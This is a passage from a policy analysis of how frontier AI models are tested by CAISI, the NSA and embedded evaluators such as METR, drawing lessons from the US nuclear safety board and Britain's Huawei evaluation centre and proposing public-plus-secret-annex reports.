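Anthropic's later behaviour is more informative. It promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the evaluators, computing power for their tests, and its misuse reports before publication. A company that had lost all confidence in the testers would probably have offered less. But Anthropic's cooperation is weak evidence of trust because it was also under pressure. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that investors would worry about a government that could switch off its models at any time. Kessler also told Congress that companies now knew his office had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed out of the voluntary process.

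OpenAI's conduct is better evidence. By August it had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News, and nobody is known to have required this. But it disliked the wider process. When the government let it begin a limited preview of GPT-5.6 in June, OpenAI said this kind of government access should not "become the long-term default". Both companies pressed the administration to write down how it would review models.

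These statements suggest that the companies trusted CAISI's testers more than they trusted the officials who could act on the results. Anthropic even supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided a law set out a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Why a company may want a tester that keeps secrets

A private report keeps unfixed flaws from attackers and unreleased abilities from competitors. It also spares the company embarrassment in front of customers and investors. Davies's public post about Fable 5 shows the commercial risk of going public. After the ban, SiliconANGLE reported that his jailbreak was believed to have prompted it, although later reporting pointed to Amazon.

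The public, by contrast, most needs the unfavourable results, but if the tester is silent, it hears about them only when a company discloses them. Suppose hypothetically that CAISI privately praises the safeguards of six models and criticises those of four. If the companies repeat only the praise, the public hears the same thing as if CAISI had tested only six models and praised them all.

Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". But an unnamed official said that CAISI had found Anthropic's first fixes inadequate. Both accounts may be true, since strong safeguards can still have a flaw worth fixing. CAISI issued no public report on the tests, so readers had only Anthropic's paraphrase and the official's anonymous remark to go on.

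Secrecy also hurt Anthropic, because a company that prefers a discreet evaluator gives up independent evidence it could cite publicly. If CAISI had published its findings when Fable 5 came out, Anthropic could have pointed to them on 12 June, and Commerce would have had to explain what had changed in three days. Instead, Anthropic had to defend its model mainly with its own tests.

Secrecy could make companies trust CAISI more and everyone else trust it less. The companies wanted findings about their models kept confidential, but they wanted the government to be open about its rules. In August the administration kept the rules private too.

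### Private testers inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic tried a different arrangement, described in *An update on independent evaluators*, that gave six staff of the nonprofit METR access much like an employee's. In mid-November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | CAISSI | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
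|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Models before and after release, often with fewer safeguards | Six people with employee-like access | Embedded, each within an agreed scope |
| Publication | The White House reportedly paused public reports in June | Anthropic cannot veto reports | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Company's rights not public; classified material stays secret | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
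| Funding | $10 million a year from the government | METR relies mainly on donations | Varies; METR and Transluce are nonprofits, Goodfire is a business |
| Colleagues who buy or restrict models for the state | Yes | No | No |

The private terms on publication are clearly better for the public. METR can criticise Anthropic without asking a White House office, and Anthropic cannot stop the report. METR's staff may also learn things that a test of the finished model would miss, such as how Anthropic trains the model or responds to internal warnings. METR's terms are not typical even at Anthropic, whose other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

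Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But a bank cannot remove its examiners, and their regulator can punish it, whereas METR has no legal power over Anthropic and presumably stays only while the company agrees. METR can publish its findings, however, while bank examiners' reports are generally confidential by law.

Evaluators' financial ties to AI companies and dependence on them also create problems. Before these arrangements, METR had a policy of refusing payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepted free use of their models. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, is a business, and OpenAI's rival Anthropic has been a shareholder since 2025. METR now works inside both companies, which lets it compare them, but if the small nonprofit criticised one too harshly, it could lose access that it cannot get elsewhere.

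The right to redact could also matter a lot, because "narrow" redactions might cover only a password or a training method, or they might remove the detail that makes a finding serious. METR's work on the Hugging Face attack suggests that private testers can report bad news about a company that lets them in, although that attack was already public. Reporting will be harder when an embedded assessor finds a serious problem that nobody outside the company knows about.

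Private testers also lack the secret knowledge that brought the security agencies into AI testing, so they would still need the Energy Department's help to judge a model's answers about nuclear weapons.

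## Ways to keep classified evaluation open to checking

A classified benchmark cannot be opened to public attack, as proposed ciphers are in NIST's competitions, and private testers inside AI companies cannot see state secrets. Two older arrangements gave people with clearances access to sensitive work and still produced blunt public findings. In the United States, a civilian board oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites. In Britain, a centre in Oxfordshire examined telecoms equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei.

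### The nuclear safety board

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to advise the energy secretary on safety at the plants and laboratories that build and maintain nuclear weapons. The Energy Department both owns and regulates these sites, so without the board it would be the only judge of its own work. The board should have five members, appointed by the president. It had about 90 staff in 2019 and kept inspectors at five of the sites, according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020).

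The board can make recommendations, but it cannot fine anyone or close a plant. The secretary must accept or reject each recommendation in writing and publish the reasons. The board can also demand a report by a certain date, which the secretary must by law provide. After its recommendation about facilities in South Carolina that handle tritium, a radioactive gas used in weapons, was rejected, the board required the department to report yearly on how it was protecting the workers there.

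The 1988 law entitled the board to "ready access" to whatever places, people and information the board itself considered necessary. The secretary could refuse a person only for lacking a clearance or for not needing the information to do their job. In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which narrowed that right in several ways:

- It left out the words "as the Board considers necessary", so the department would decide what the board needed.
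- It let officials withhold drafts and exclude the board from meetings where staff were still deliberating.
- It exempted facilities where an accident would have only local effects.
- It defined the public as people outside a site's boundaries, which removed workers from the board's responsibility.

The same month, the department's nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA, stopped board staff from attending deliberations about the safety of nuclear explosives at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles weapons. The staff had attended them since at least 1993.

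The department argued that its old rules had made it unclear whether the board was an adviser or a regulator. The directors of its laboratories had complained that the board was becoming a regulator in practice, even of work unrelated to weapons. Their concern about the board's scope is fair, but it doesn't justify letting the department choose what its overseer sees. GAO found that several provisions of the department's new rules conflicted with the law.

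Congress sided with the board in December 2019, amending the law to cover workers and to clarify when the secretary could refuse access. The board took this to mean that its right of access had "no exceptions", according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 24 No. 14*. The department replaced the order in June 2020, and in 2022 the two agencies signed an access agreement that Congress had required.

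The settlement lasted about four years. In April 2026 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) complained to the energy secretary about a March memorandum in which the department asserted that the secretary could refuse access to anything the department judged outside the board's jurisdiction. In July the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress that the department had explicitly denied eight requests in six months, and called its access problems "the most significant in its history". The board had been unable to finish a review of the electrical testers at Pantex, which must not send stray current into a nuclear explosive. Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the dispute was still going on in late November.

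Department officials justified the eight refusals by saying that a meeting was "pre-decisional", that a document was for internal use, or that a schedule went beyond the board's mission. They never cited a missing clearance, the usual reason for keeping overseers out, because these overseers had clearances.

The board had also been down to one member, Patricia Lee, since October 2025, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). The Spokesman-Review reported GAO's warning that after a year without a quorum of three, the board could offer essentially only nonbinding advice. Some department officials cited the missing quorum as a reason not to answer the board's requests. A president who dislikes an overseer can therefore weaken it by not appointing members, without changing the law.

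The public knows about the refusals because the law requires the board to report them to Congress every six months. No comparable list exists for CAISSI. A regular account of what an evaluator asked for and did not get would take little work to produce and could leave out any secrets.

### The Huawei centre

Huawei supplied much of the equipment in Britain's telephone and internet networks, and the government worried that flaws in it could let an attacker spy on calls or shut a network down. In November 2010 Huawei opened a testing centre in Banbury under an agreement with the government. The centre's staff, who later numbered about 40, examined Huawei's products and source code. They were employed by Huawei but needed the same level of clearance as members of the intelligence services.

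Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee called this a "self-policing arrangement" that was unlikely to provide enough assurance or appear to do so. The committee had assumed the intelligence agency GCHQ ran the centre. The UK Government (2013) reprinted the criticism in its reply and promised a review.

The UK Government's review, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), kept the centre's staff on Huawei's payroll because Huawei had confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have made it harder to show the suppliers' code to outsiders. To compensate, the review gave GCHQ the lead in appointing the centre's senior staff and created an oversight board, with a GCHQ official as chair, a Huawei executive as deputy, and members from government departments and telecoms companies. Auditors with clearances would check every year that Huawei's headquarters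 was not interfering with the centre.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's conclusions grew harsher as the centre learned more. In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), the board judged that the risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2018 Annual Report* (2018), it offered only limited assurance that they could be managed in the long term.

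The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* records that Huawei had supplied five versions of one 5G base station to four British operators, so the centre had to examine each version separately. Huawei's engineers had left in basic mistakes, such as default passwords. When they repaired a group of critical flaws in one type of equipment, they introduced another major one. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them.

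Huawei executives sat on the board that unanimously agreed this report. The members also decided they did not need a confidential annex, so the public could read their full assessment. This is good evidence that people with clearances, working under an intelligence agency, can publish bad news about the company that pays them. It is weaker evidence that they would do so for any company, because British officials had less reason to protect a Chinese manufacturer than a British one. CAISI similarly found it easier to publish reports on Chinese models than on American ones.

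According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*, Ernst & Young checked the centre's independence from Huawei but not the quality of its technical work, which GCHQ reviewed itself. GCHQ also approved the testing programme and had the final say if the oversight board disagreed. No outsider checked the centre's independence from GCHQ.

GCHQ also intercepts communications, so a flaw in equipment that other countries use could be valuable to it. The centre normally reported each flaw to the cyber agency, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. In 2019 it delayed giving Huawei the full details of at least one serious flaw so that British operators could protect their networks first. The reason was sensible, but only insiders could judge whether the delay was longer than necessary.

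The centre also depended on Huawei's cooperation. In 2020 the hardware for six of its nine requests arrived late, a problem the auditors had raised before. A contractual matter also limited which products the cyber agency could choose to test. The HCSEC Oversight Board concluded that the late deliveries had not harmed the centre's work, but it insisted that the agency must be free to choose the products it tests.

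### Research centres as a second opinion

The NSA's classified benchmark for AI models has no outside reviewer. In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed adding one. The Pentagon would choose assessors from research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, that the government funds but outside organisations run. A centre would assess a model before the agencies made their decision. The Federation compares this to FedRAMP, the programme in which assessors examine cloud services before federal agencies authorise them.

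The plan would also have NIST publish criteria for "trusted partners", the organisations that get early access to a covered frontier model. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, but the criteria would be public, so a hospital, for example, could check whether it qualified. This part seems worth adopting with or without the rest, because it requires no secret information.

The research centres' independence is more doubtful. The Federation points out that their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from the AI companies they would assess. But the same contracts make them dependent on the Pentagon. The NSA sponsors one centre on the Federation's list, at the Institute for Defense Analyses. That centre's staff might hesitate to tell the NSA that its threshold was wrong.

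A dependent reviewer can still catch honest mistakes, such as faulty test software, because the NSA would presumably want to know about those. For less welcome findings, the reviewer needs protection. Another department could choose the centre and pay it on a multi-year contract, and the centre could have the right to report disagreements directly to Congress. The Energy Department's laboratories might be better candidates for some of this work, since the Pentagon is not their main sponsor.

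Extra review also takes time. The Federation of American Scientists replies that the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and suitable staff, which answers the worry about setting them up but not the worry about delaying a model. Reviewers could save time by checking a random sample of the results. Suppose the benchmark has 200 tasks and the NSA's software has marked 20 of them wrongly. The chance that a sample of 40 contains at least one of the errors is at least:

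1 − 0.9^40 ≈ 0.985

If the software had marked only two tasks wrongly, the same sample would catch an error about 36% of the time. Two errors would seldom matter unless the score was very close to the threshold, and in that case the reviewers could check everything. They could examine the threshold before any company submitted a model, so this need not delay a release.

Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* collects comments from their colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Theo Bearman worried that government testers could not keep up with the number of new models, and wanted qualified outsiders to have access too. If he is right, sharing the tests among more reviewers could speed up the process. O'Brien suggested a reserve of experts who already hold clearances and could help in emergencies. The same people could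 also review routine tests without waiting for new clearances.

### Joint work and new laws

In a letter released by his office, Senator Ted Budd asked that CAISI and the NSA work together, which would require no new institution. The NSA could run the tests that depend on secrets, while CAISI ran the others and published the results. Readers could then at least compare those results with what companies claimed. But the White House would still decide what CAISI could publish.

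The two agencies would also need to settle disagreements under a rule that, unlike the 1989 memorandum, did not favour the NSA. For example, CAISI could publish after ten working days unless the NSA identified which sentences it considered classified.

Congress could establish the office in law. In 2024, committees approved two bills that would have done this for an AI testing body at NIST: the Future of AI Innovation Act in the Senate and the AI Advancement and Reliability Act in the House. Neither passed. Both relied on voluntary standards, so the new body could have tested models but not blocked them.

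A law of this kind would make the office harder to abolish, but the nuclear board's troubles suggest that legal status alone is not enough. To protect the reports too, a bill would need to give the director a fixed term and require the office to publish and to tell Congress whenever someone blocked a report or a company refused access. It should also let the office keep working when the director's post is empty.

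Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an outline for legislation, in November 2026. It calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. It would also have companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Compulsory testing would remove one of CAISI's main weaknesses, since a company could no longer punish a critical tester by withholding its next model. The waiting period could also give reviewers more time than the 30 days in Executive Order 14409. But a government that can block training has much greater power to misuse a secret finding, so a company would need a way to see and contest the evidence.

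David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Large companies can afford compliance costs that would cripple a small rival. Congress could reduce that risk by applying the rules only to the most capable models and not letting companies choose their own testers.

The arrangements divide the work of evaluation differently:

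| Arrangement | Who sets the standard | Who judges the model | Who publishes | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Treasury, NSA and CISA | The NSA's director | Nobody has to | Only people the agencies choose |
| Federation of American Scientists | The same agencies; NIST for trusted partners | A research centre assesses it, then agencies decide | NIST, but only the partner criteria | The research centre's staff |
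| CAISI and the NSA together | The NSA for secret tests, CAISI for open ones | Each agency for its own tests | CAISI, if the White House allows it | Anyone, for the open tests |
| The 2024 bills | A body at NIST, through voluntary standards | The same body, without power to block a release | The same body | Outside experts, if the tests are open |
| Amodei's outline | Congress and the agency it puts in charge | Outside testers, with government power to block training | The law would have to settle this | Outside testers and evaluators inside the companies |

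### A report in two parts

Any of these bodies could divide its findings into a secret annex and a public statement that covers the method, the scope, a broad category of result and any dissent. The nuclear safety board did something similar when it posted a public version of an investigation into how the government makes safety components for nuclear weapons.

Take the earlier invented example of a model that scores 47% on a secret test of 200 hacking tasks, with a threshold of 50% and a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Suppose the evaluator decided in advance to call any score within two standard errors of the threshold "close", which here means from 43% to 57%. The report might then look like this:

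| | Public statement | Secret annex |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, version and digital fingerprint | Confidential details of how the company built it |
| Method | 200 hacking tasks, ten attempts at each, with safeguards off | The tasks, the answers and the testing software |
| Scope | Hacking only; nobody tested the safeguards or the model's knowledge of biology | The real systems that the tasks imitate, and any unfixed flaws |
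| Result | Close to the threshold | 94 tasks solved, a threshold of 100, and full records of the attempts |
| Outside check | A research centre re-marked 40 random tasks and found no errors | Which tasks it chose, and its notes |
| Dissent | One of three reviewers thought that more attempts would have put the model over the threshold | The failed attempts that came nearest to working |

A bank's head of security could learn from the public column that the model is nearly good enough at hacking to worry the government, that this result is uncertain, and that nobody has tested whether the model's safeguards would stop a criminal.

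The fingerprint is a hash, a short string calculated from the model's weights that changes if anyone alters them. It can be used to check whether the model in use is the one that was inspected. The Huawei centre had to establish the same thing for the software it inspected, and by the end of 2019 it had done so for eight versions of Huawei's products. Anyone could calculate and compare the hash of an open AI model, but for a closed model an evaluator inside the company would have to do it.

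Officials could publish a hash of the secret annex too, after adding a long random string to the text so that nobody could use the hash to test guesses about the contents. If a judge or a congressional committee opened the annex years later, they could use the hash to check whether anyone had changed it.

Even a short public statement might help a developer aim just below the threshold, but broad categories make this harder. An exact score out of 200 has 201 possible values and can carry up to log₂ 201 ≈ 7.7 bits, while three categories carry at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. A company could still estimate the threshold by submitting many versions of a model, though the statement would add little to that risk because the executive order already lets developers ask whether a model is covered.

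To give criminals less help, the evaluator could wait to publish until the company had fixed any specific flaws, and could publish the same kind of statement for every model it tested. The Huawei reports are somewhat reassuring because they described the kinds of flaws in Huawei's equipment in more detail than the example above, and the cyber agency knew of no attack in Britain that had used the flaws from 2019. But an attack could have gone unnoticed, and a report on weapons might have to leave out more than a report on hacking.

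Readers would have little reason to trust the public statement if the NSA could rewrite it. The reviewers should write the parts about their check and any dissent. The NSA could remove properly classified details, but it should have to mark each removal and explain it to Congress.
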